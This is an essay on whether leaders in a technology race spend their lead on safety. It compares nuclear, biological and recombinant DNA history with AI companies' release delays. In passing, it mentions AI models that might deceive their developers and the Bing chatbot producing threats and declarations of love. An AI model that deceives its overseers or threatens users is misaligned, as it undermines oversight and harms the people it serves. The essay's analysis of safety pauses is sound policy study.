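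Progress resumed in spring 1948, when Los Alamos tried new cores, the part of the bomb that holds the nuclear material, in the three Sandstone tests. One design, the levitated core, left a gap so that the outer metal could gather speed before it hit the center, which gave 75% more explosive power from the same material. Another saved scarce plutonium by adding enriched uranium, which was more plentiful. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark 4, used both designs, and production began in March 1949.

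### How much of the slowness was deliberate

American bomb production slowed between 1945 and 1947, mostly because of demobilization and worn reactors. The country had built three bombs in the summer of 1945 alone, but its output then fell to four in a year. The scientists who left Los Alamos wanted their old jobs back, and nobody in government had asked them to stop work for the sake of safety. Engineers shut the B Reactor to protect the future supply of bombs.

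Groves closed some plants, but he did so to save effort. Time reported that in late 1945 he told the Senate the country should keep making bombs until a workable international policy existed, at a cost of $500 million a year. Once the reactor trouble eased and the new designs worked, output rose from four bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949. If the government had been holding back on purpose, it would have had to decide to start again, but the only decisions on record were about how to speed up production.

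Washington may still have tolerated the delays more easily because it expected a long monopoly. It would probably have tried harder to keep its scientists and repair its reactors if it had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. In economists' models of patent races, a leader also works less hard as its lead grows. But the effort the United States saved went to peacetime life, not to making the bomb safer.

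### The attempt to trade the monopoly

American and British officials and scientists thought early about giving up the lead in return for safety from an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven plans for international control from July 1944 to June 1946, one of them Soviet. In April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other country could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States would certainly not remain the only country with it indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

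In September 1945, according to the Department of Energy, Stimson wanted Truman to approach the Soviets directly and offer to stop all work on atomic weapons if they did the same. The United States might also lock away its existing bombs. He warned that Soviet suspicion would grow if the United States negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) allowed for a Soviet bomb in anything from four to twenty years, so his case for acting at once didn't depend on a particular forecast. Another adviser backed him in a memorandum that the State Department later published. Both men described an offer that required Britain to stop too.

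Stimson presented his plan to the Cabinet on September 21, his last day in office. The members mostly discussed whether to share information about the bomb, which was not the core of his plan. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman told Stimson he agreed with him but never fully committed to the proposal.

Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London hoping the American nuclear monopoly would make the Soviets more cooperative. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved little.

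In November Byrnes asked Bush for a plan to take to the British and Canadians. Bush proposed control in stages through the United Nations, and Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves replied in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, where they assumed that the country would keep making the explosive material. They wrote that once the talks had gone far enough, the president could announce that the United States would build no more bombs, and the country could store the material as metal bars for future power plants.

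Truman never made the announcement, though this plan came closer than any other official plan to spending the lead before the Soviets had agreed to stop. It would have given up little of that lead. Plutonium and enriched uranium were the hardest parts of a bomb to make, so the United States could have kept stockpiling them and gone back to building bombs whenever it wanted.

The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a board of five consultants under Lilienthal, which reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could do less dangerous work under license, such as research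 with small reactors.

The board's plan was meant to make cheating easy to spot. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that a plant was secretly making bombs. Under the plan, any plant that didn't belong to the authority would be a violation, whatever it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized those on its territory would alert everyone else long before it had a bomb.

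*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes a section on the transition, which the consultants knew would take time. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not when it proposed the plan, and not necessarily when the authority began work.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them in the Security Council, according to Y-12, the Tennessee plant that had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He presented the Baruch Plan on June 14, 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons first. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded the first Crossroads bomb. The United Nations commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union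 and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of events. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspection and given up control of their uranium before the Americans gave up their bombs. If the agreement had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its arsenal, and the Soviets would have lost several years of work. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs first and then hoped that Stalin wasn't building any. A leader who offers to trade its lead will usually want to give it up last, while a follower will want the leader to give it up first.

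### Whether control could have worked

Historians disagree about how much was lost. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein argued that neither country was willing to take the risks the other demanded, and he held American policy partly responsible. On this view, Washington designed an offer that protected its monopoly to the end, so the Soviet refusal is weak evidence of how Stalin would have responded to a fairer one.

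David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a different American approach would have changed much. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He wanted the bomb for power and prestige as well as defense, and was very unlikely to let foreigners inspect his country.

Holloway's view seems more likely, at least for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which would have required a secretive dictatorship to let an international body own its mines. The evidence against Stimson's simpler offer is weaker. If both sides had stopped weapons work while they talked, the Soviets would have had to reveal much less at first. But the Americans would have struggled to check whether the Soviets had stopped, since the CIA couldn't work out how far the Soviet program had got even after three years of trying.

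Either way, the United States didn't find out. American production continued throughout more than a year of talks about stopping. In Carlsmith's terms, Stimson wanted collective restraint, not for the United States to burn its lead alone.

### Safety work on reactors and bombs

During the monopoly, some people did work on preventing accidents, a narrower kind of safety. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Its members asked what would happen if a reactor ran out of control and released its radioactive contents, and how far from reactors people should live.

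By 1950 the committee had a rule of thumb. The distance to the edge of the empty zone, in miles, should be

0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat)

Under the formula, a Hanford reactor at its original design power of 250,000 kilowatts would need a radius of five miles, and a reactor four times as powerful would need only twice that. The formula was crude, but it gave engineers a specific figure to debate.

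The committee could also slow reactor development. It objected to a powerful test reactor near Chicago, and in 1949 the commission chose a remote site in Idaho for such work. Teller later recalled that people nicknamed his group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The committee had less effect on the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Its members worried about Hanford because the chain reaction in a reactor there would speed up if it lost its cooling water, but the commission kept the Hanford reactors running and started to build more.

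At Los Alamos, safety rules tended to follow deaths. Harry Daghlian died in September 1945 after dropping a brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then banned hands-on experiments of this kind and ran them by remote control.

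The early bombs were also dangerous to the people who carried them. The crew that bombed Hiroshima loaded the explosive charge after takeoff, in case the plane crashed on the runway. This wasn't possible with the Nagasaki bomb, so its crew took off with the nuclear core already inside. The Mark 4 was the first bomb designed for the crew to insert the core in flight, according to *U.S. Deployed Nuclear/Thermonuclear Weapons* (2024). A crash on takeoff might then set off the ordinary explosives but would not cause a nuclear explosion.

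This work was useful and cheap, and none of it required the United States to stop making bombs. When safety conflicted with the supply of plutonium, the country put plutonium first.

### The four questions

The United States knew in both periods that it was ahead, but not by how much. In 1944 its leaders were slow to believe that Germany was out of the race, and in August 1949 the CIA thought that the monopoly would last almost four more years, five days before it ended. A leader can therefore be sure that it is first without knowing when to end a pause.

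The United States didn't deliberately slow down in either period. It moved slowly between the end of the war and early 1948 for other reasons, and it used very little of that time for safety. The people who worked hardest on the larger danger, such as Bush, Stimson and Oppenheimer, spent their time on diplomacy and had no power to stop production during the talks.

An American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test on a flight from Japan to Alaska on September 3, 1949, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announced the test on September 23. The Soviets had reached the point the Americans had reached in July 1945, so the United States had lost its monopoly but was still ahead. The American government responded by building weapons faster, and within months Truman had ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb.

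The Soviets got the Nagasaki design from spies, and much of their speed came from knowing that a bomb was possible. An American pause would have removed neither advantage. If the Americans had stopped production in 1946, they would still have had bombs, and the Soviets would still have needed about three more years to get one. The United States could have paused alone for a year or two without losing its lead, though few people in Washington could have known that at the time.

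### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Apart from accidents, an atomic bomb explodes only when someone decides to use it, so the main danger was what governments would do with it. Physicists couldn't have removed that danger with another year of research. A misaligned AI would be dangerous even if everyone who controlled it meant well, and a year of laboratory work might reduce that danger. The United States had much less technical safety work to do between 1945 and 1949 than an AI company would have, so its failure to pause for that work is weak evidence about what a company would do.

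A misaligned AI would threaten its owner first, while a working bomb mainly threatens the other side. An AI frontrunner that believes this has a selfish reason to be careful that Truman lacked. Reactors are a closer analogy to AI, since a runaway reactor harms the people who run it. The government did pay for reactor safety, but only as long as this didn't reduce plutonium production.

The danger of the bomb was also well understood. Before the first test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could settle the question without delaying the project, using calculations that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up in 1946. AI developers cannot calculate whether a new model will deceive them, so they need more time to check than the physicists did. They will also find it harder to convince anyone that the time is necessary, whereas Truman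 needed no persuading after Hiroshima that atomic bombs could destroy cities.

In other ways the United States was in a much easier position than any AI company. It had one serious rival, and no domestic competitor could overtake it while it waited. The government owned the plants and the bombs. Its monopoly lasted four years, while the leading American AI companies are at most about three months apart. If a government took over AI development, as Aschenbrenner expects, the takeover would bring some of these advantages, but it would also bring in officials like Byrnes, who saw a lead as leverage over the other side.

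## The hydrogen bomb decision, and leaders that did hold back

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the United States was still ahead but no longer the only nuclear power. For the next five months a small group of officials and scientists argued, mostly in secret, about whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. Some of the government's most senior scientific advisers proposed not building it, and argued that the American lead made this safe. This is the closest parallel in the nuclear arms race to the choice an AI frontrunner would face.

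An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a plane or ship can carry.

### The advisers who said no

Eight of the nine members of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30, 1949. They gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but warned that only full tests could show whether a design worked (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight opposed such an effort and hoped the world could avoid the weapon altogether.

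The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. The majority, in a statement written by James Conant and signed by Oppenheimer and four others, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought holding back would set an example and put some limits on total war. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in the minority, called the weapon evil "in any light", but wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test.

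Both groups expected the objection that the Soviets might build the Super anyway. The majority answered that American work on it wouldn't deter the Soviets, and that if they used one, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi made the same argument. The United States had about 170 bombs by the end of that year, and the Soviets had only just tested their first.

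The advisers argued that the country was so far ahead with one weapon that it could safely fall behind on another. They didn't propose to wait some months and then go on, which is what Amodei and Aschenbrenner mean by spending a lead. An AI company would be in a position similar to the country's if its present models were good enough to keep its customers and protect its security without building a more dangerous kind of system.

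In the same report, the committee asked for more production of bomb material, more battlefield weapons, and quick progress on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient. Even if Truman had taken all of its advice, American bomb-making would have sped up.

A long lead didn't make these scientists more cautious. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Conant supported work on the Super from early 1947 until September 1949, while the United States had a monopoly, and turned against it only after the Soviet test. They probably did so because the Super had been a distant research project until the test led other scientists to demand a crash program. Fermi had changed his mind more than once, and in 1949 he reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

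### The replies

Edward Teller, a physicist who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb since the war, made his main argument in a 1945 letter to Fermi. He wrote that if the weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, and opponents could only delay it by some years. He also thought that knowing the full danger would give international control a firmer basis.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, believed that one of his memoranda had started the debate. In November, Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, answered the moral objection by arguing that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and said that an American decision to abstain wouldn't stop anyone else. Senator Brien McMahon, in *The Chairman of the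 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, also pressed for an all-out effort and described the decision as one of the gravest any president had faced.

These replies answer the majority's position better than the minority's. If Stalin was going to build the bomb whatever America did, setting an example was pointless. But Fermi and Rabi had proposed asking him for a pledge not to build it. The United States never asked, though doing so would have taken only a few months and was unlikely to endanger a country with 170 atomic bombs.

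The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, told Truman that it could not settle the question by itself and that a single Super could destroy 100 square miles or more. Lilienthal, its chairman, and two of the other four commissioners sided with the scientists. Truman then asked the secretaries of state and defense and Lilienthal to advise him.

Truman made the decision on January 31, 1950. In a widely repeated account of the meeting, which lasted only a few minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When his advisers said they could, he said there was no choice. He wrote to Lilienthal that day, telling him to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). In public, he said that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the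 hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). Two days later, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, for passing atomic secrets to the Soviets. In March, Truman approved a full-scale effort.

In 1954 a government board examined whether Oppenheimer, the scientist who had argued most prominently for restraint, was a security risk. Its lawyer asked him whether the majority of the advisory committee had opposed only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records his reply: "No. It opposed the program." The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance, which could have discouraged later advisers from recommending that a leader wait.

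### What a delay would have cost

Twenty-five years later, the physicist Herbert York tried to estimate how much the United States would have lost by taking the committee's advice, starting with the dates of the tests. York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller helped to found. He published the estimate in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which he expanded into a book, *The Advisors* (1976).

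| Date | Country | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | George and Item | First fusion experiments |
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | First true hydrogen bomb, 10 megatons, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | Largest fission bomb, 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | Partly fusion, 0.4 megatons, small enough to drop from a plane |
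| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry, 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, over a megaton |

In early 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission bomb to set off a fusion explosion of any size, which made Mike possible. The Soviet bomb of 1953 didn't use such a design, and its builders couldn't scale it up very far.

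York then supposed that Truman had refused and that the Soviets had ignored his example. The United States would still have tested boosted bombs and King, perhaps sooner, because the timing of the 1952 tests depended on when Mike was ready. Joe 4 would therefore have matched the largest American bomb but not exceeded it. But it would have alarmed Washington, and York assumed that the United States would have started a crash program at once.

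The real program took nearly three years to get from Truman's decision to Mike. At the same pace, a later program starting in August 1953 would have reached that point in the spring of 1956. York thought the later program would have been faster, since it would have had better computers, results from the boosted-bomb tests and three more years of theory. He estimated that the first American hydrogen bomb would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

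He was less sure about the Soviet date. In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviets still succeed in November 1955. In the world he thought most probable, they take until 1957 or 1958, because no Mike test has shown them that a much better design exists.

| | What happened | York's most probable world | York's worst plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 – April 1956 | September 1955 – April 1956 |
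| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | Roughly 1 to 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

York thought even a five-month Soviet lead would have meant little, since a country usually needs several years to turn one successful test into a large number of weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein adds on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviets' 200, as well as long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory.

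York also described a best case, in which neither country has found the design by the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev are in power, and the two agree not to build it. He gave this much less than an even chance, but he thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

### What the Soviet records change

York wrote before the Soviet program's history was public. The fullest account is by German Goncharov, who helped design the 1955 bomb. He knows the program from the inside, but he also has a reason to praise his colleagues.

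The Soviets had started earlier than the American advisers knew. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Fuchs gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of the American Super in March 1948, and Stalin had a translation the next month. In June the government set up a special team of theorists under Igor Tamm. That autumn one of them, Andrei Sakharov, thought of the layered design that became Joe 4. So York was probably right to assume that Joe 4 was coming anyway, and the majority was too hopeful in doubting that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, since they had one in six.

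But the 1948 orders were only to check whether the American idea would work. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, writes that senior Soviet officials waited for Truman's announcement before making any new decision, though they had recommendations from mid-1949. They met to discuss the hydrogen bomb four days after the announcement, and on February 26 the government ordered its scientists to build one. This seems to support Fermi and Rabi, because the Soviet decision followed the American one almost immediately.

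The sequence doesn't prove much about what Stalin would have done if Truman had refused. Soviet officials spent the summer of 1949 preparing their first atomic bomb, which was reason enough to put off another project. Sakharov, who became a famous critic of the arms race, concluded in his memoirs that Teller had been right on this point. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. He knew the program from inside, but not Stalin's private reasoning.

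York's belief that American tests helped the Soviets holds up better. When the Soviets learned of the 1952 tests, the head of the secret police, Lavrenti Beria, told the scientists to work harder on the design they already had. But the Bravo test of March 1954 convinced the scientists that the Americans had found something better, and within about a month they worked out the key idea of using the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. If Truman had refused to develop the hydrogen bomb, they would not have had the clue from Bravo.

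The Soviet physicists might not have needed it for long. Zel'dovich and Sakharov had already proposed a two-part bomb in January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, and were wrong only about what would compress the second part. Their laboratory had also just abandoned a rival design, which freed people to look for a new one. A delay until 1957 or 1958 seems too long for a group this close, and the most likely date is probably between York's two.

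York's American dates are also uncertain. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash program, since they found it while preparing the George test, which the government had ordered in response to the first Soviet bomb. If the idea had come a year later than York supposed, then in his worst case the Soviets would have been ahead by a year or more. Wellerstein still doubts that this would have mattered much, because he thinks America's fission bombs would have deterred an attack.

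Truman's decision gave the United States a three-year lead in testing hydrogen bombs, but its lead in usable weapons was much shorter, since Bravo came only 20 months before the Soviet equivalent. By 1956 the lead had vanished in one respect, because the Soviets had dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft before the Americans did. In the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York said he thought American policy had made the arms race go much faster than the country's security required, simply because the United States was richer and had more ideas. A leader in AI could also speed up the race if followers rely partly on its discoveries.

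Truman knew that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb years earlier than the CIA expected, and he had no way of learning how far they had got with a hydrogen bomb. A leader who knew that a rival was six years from success could reasonably wait, but Truman had to decide without that knowledge, as an AI company would.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

American presidents did hold back on other occasions. Between late 1958 and September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. It had conducted nearly 200 tests, compared with fewer than 90 Soviet ones, and had more than 7,000 warheads, compared with fewer than 1,000.

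The Soviets announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a test series. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Both sides hurried to test before stopping. The United States set off 77 explosions that year, more than in the previous three years combined. The Soviets resumed testing and fired their last shots before the pause in early November.

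The pause applied only to testing, so factories could keep making designs that had already passed their tests, and the American stockpile roughly tripled to about 22,000 warheads by the end of 1961. The United States gave up the chance to improve its weapons for 34 months but lost little of its existing advantage.

Diplomats used the pause to negotiate, and scientists studied how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Los Alamos also did work that more closely resembles alignment. Weapons designers worried that some warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their ordinary explosive at a single point. They would normally have checked this with a nuclear test, but Eisenhower instead let them run tiny experiments in which the nuclear reaction released no more energy than a few pounds of explosive. The pause therefore made some safety work harder, which is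 the problem Carlsmith foresees with a strict ban on dangerous AI development.

Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing, but it waited another 20 months while the talks continued. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes a July 1961 Kremlin meeting at which Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and only Sakharov openly objected. Sakharov said that new tests would bring little technical gain and would damage international security. The Soviets resumed on September 1, and in October they exploded the largest bomb ever built, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

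The United States kept its overall lead, but it resented what had happened. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the country had learned enough about secret preparations never to offer another uninspected moratorium. The next year, the three powers signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had been developing germ weapons since the Second World War, and in the 1960s it tested how they would spread over large areas. Officials believed that the American program was among the most advanced in the world, though they knew little about the Soviet one. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced, without asking for anything in return, that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defenses such as vaccines.

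Nixon's government had spent about six months reviewing the weapons and found little military use for them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather, and can infect the side that released them. They are also cheap, so a country that showed they worked would mainly help poorer countries that couldn't afford nuclear bombs. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said he would never use germs, even in reply to a germ attack, because he would use nuclear weapons instead. Twenty years earlier, the General Advisory Committee had similarly argued that the United States could answer a Super with atomic bombs, but Nixon was giving up a weapon that his generals didn't much want.

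The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and the government converted part of its main germ warfare laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. The United States has never reversed the renunciation. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first countries to sign a treaty banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, and in the 1970s built the largest germ weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he inspected their old sites in 1991. A leader can stop completely and still fail to convince a rival, though in this case the United States lost nothing it thought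 it needed.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to another's. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make poisons, that they lacked in nature. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group feared that altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers and spread.

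Berg's group was at the front of the field. It included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who a year earlier had led the first experiments in which bacteria copied recombined DNA. Berg himself had already postponed a tumor virus experiment after another scientist raised the danger. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They ranked experiments by likely risk and matched each level with precautions, from ordinary care to sealed laboratories. They also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and asked researchers not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules based on these ideas in 1976 and relaxed them over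 the following years as the dangers turned out to be smaller than feared.

The pause before Asilomar is the closest of these cases to what advocates of spending a lead have in mind. The leaders in the field stopped because of a danger in the technology itself, worked out safeguards, and then resumed. But they gave up only a few kinds of experiment, and the pause lasted seven months, which was only long enough to agree on precautions. Researchers did most of the safety work, such as breeding the weakened bacteria, after Asilomar.

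Commercial interests were also less of an obstacle than they would be now. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, but Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first large company based on it, until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and that such an agreement would be much harder to reach once many of them worked for companies.

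### What separates the cases

| Case | Did the leader hold back? | Value of what it gave up or would have given up | Did others join? | Whom the danger threatened first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | No | Very high | No agreement | The other side |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | No | Officials thought it very high | Nobody asked them | The other side |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes, for 34 months | Moderate | Yes, until the Soviets left | People everywhere, through fallout |
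| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, permanently | Low | Many signed a treaty, and the Soviets cheated | The other side, and possibly the user |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, for 7 months | Low | Yes | The scientists and their neighbors |

The value of what a leader would give up best fits the pattern of who held back. Each of those leaders kept something that did the same job, whether a growing stockpile, nuclear weapons or the rest of molecular biology. The hydrogen bomb does not fit as neatly, because the advisers said that America had a substitute there too, and York's reconstruction suggests they were right. Truman went ahead because of what he thought the bomb would be worth to Stalin. A company that could safely do without its next model may likewise build it if it thinks a rival's version would ruin the company.

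Leaders seem more likely to hold back when others join them, but Nixon did so first and alone. He could because he didn't mind much whether the Soviets followed. Eisenhower cared a great deal, since both countries improved their main weapon by testing it, and he stopped testing only when the Soviets did. With something as valuable as advanced AI, a leader would be more likely to act like Eisenhower than like Nixon.

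The biologists were the people most likely to catch whatever escaped from their laboratories, which gave them a selfish reason for care. Fallout from nuclear tests had a similar but weaker effect. By the late 1950s, radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in American milk and children's teeth, and many voters wanted the tests to stop. Nobody in Washington expected a hydrogen bomb to harm Americans unless someone used one. A misaligned AI is much more like an escaped germ than a bomb in this respect, because it could harm the people who built it, but this gives them a selfish reason for care only if they believe in the danger. The biologists believed in the danger because they had found it themselves, whereas a chief executive usually hears about it from someone else.

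Five cases can't show which of the three conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. The DNA pause had all three, for example, and the atomic monopoly had none. The three examples of restraint were also chosen because somebody held back, so they can't show how often leaders do. All three are famous and well documented, and in each the people who held back were mostly Americans, between 1958 and 1975.

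The bias could go either way. A company or government that quietly decides not to pursue something dangerous may leave no record for historians to find. But leaders have also pressed ahead with many technologies without any debate, and nobody thinks to list those as failures of restraint. Some well-known acts of restraint don't count because the country wasn't in front, as when Sweden gave up its plans for an atomic bomb in the 1960s. Estimating how often leaders slow down would require listing the technologies in which one competitor had a clear lead and faced a known danger, before looking at what the leader did.

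## Company promises to put safety first, and what came of them

AI companies have already faced smaller versions of this choice. Between 2021 and early 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a system that was better than any available to the public, or promised a large share of their resources to safety. They also published rules for what they would do if a rival was less careful. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its rules so that its main promise to slow down applies only when it is well ahead.

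### Google's chatbot, 2021 to 2023

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to let outsiders try their work. Executives refused, at least once saying that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began to let small groups of users try LaMDA in a few tightly limited demonstrations.

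Google had good reason to think it was ahead, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all of these models, in 2017. It held back the release but kept building larger models. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, which had about four times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as LaMDA. Google did spend some of the time on safety, training LaMDA to avoid harmful answers using examples that people had rated.

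Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that makes things up could damage a search engine's reputation, and one that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. CNBC reported that when staff asked in December 2022 whether Google had missed its chance, its leaders talked about the risk to its reputation.

The release of a rival's chatbot, ChatGPT, led Google to abandon this caution within weeks. According to The New York Times, Google said in a January 2023 presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that staff who reviewed Bard had judged it not ready and that a manager overruled them. The manager partly disputed this account.

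### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it worried that a release would set off a race. It published some of the resulting research that year, including a way to train a model using a written list of principles.

Of the cases here, Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude comes closest to what advocates of spending a lead have in mind. The company believed Claude was better than any model available to the public, gave its fear of a race as a reason for waiting, and did safety work in the meantime. But it wasn't really the frontrunner for long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August 2022 and also kept it private, so Anthropic could compare Claude with the models on sale but not with GPT-4.

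Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day as GPT-4. It had already explained that a release would do less to speed up the field because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. By then, ChatGPT had taken the consumer market. Amodei told Time in 2024 that he suspected waiting to release Claude had been the right decision, though he didn't think it was clear-cut.

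Anthropic survived the delay and has since raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. But at the time the company was about a year old, with no chatbot on the market and no shareholders expecting revenue from one the next quarter. Holding back a product is easier for a company in that position than for one whose customers are already paying for the previous version. Anthropic also kept improving the model while it waited, so it gave up sales and publicity but not research time.

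### GPT-4's months of testing and its year in front

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. At launch, it said it had spent six months aligning the model. In the accompanying report on the model's risks, it described eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI used what they found in further training. By OpenAI's own measurements, the finished GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content.

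OpenAI wrote that one reason it took so long to release GPT-4 was its fear of a race that would lower safety standards. It had also asked forecasters how it could release the model without speeding up the rest of the field. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already released using an older model, did more than GPT-4 to start the race. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had put GPT-4 into the Bing search engine five weeks before the official launch, and the Bing chatbot was soon producing threats and declarations of love.

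OpenAI was then in front for almost a year. In April 2023, when an open letter was calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He didn't present this as a pause. OpenAI was short of chips and busy adding features to GPT-4, and by November Altman was talking about work on GPT-5. Since a company may also not be training its next model because it is still planning it, the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was spending its lead on alignment.

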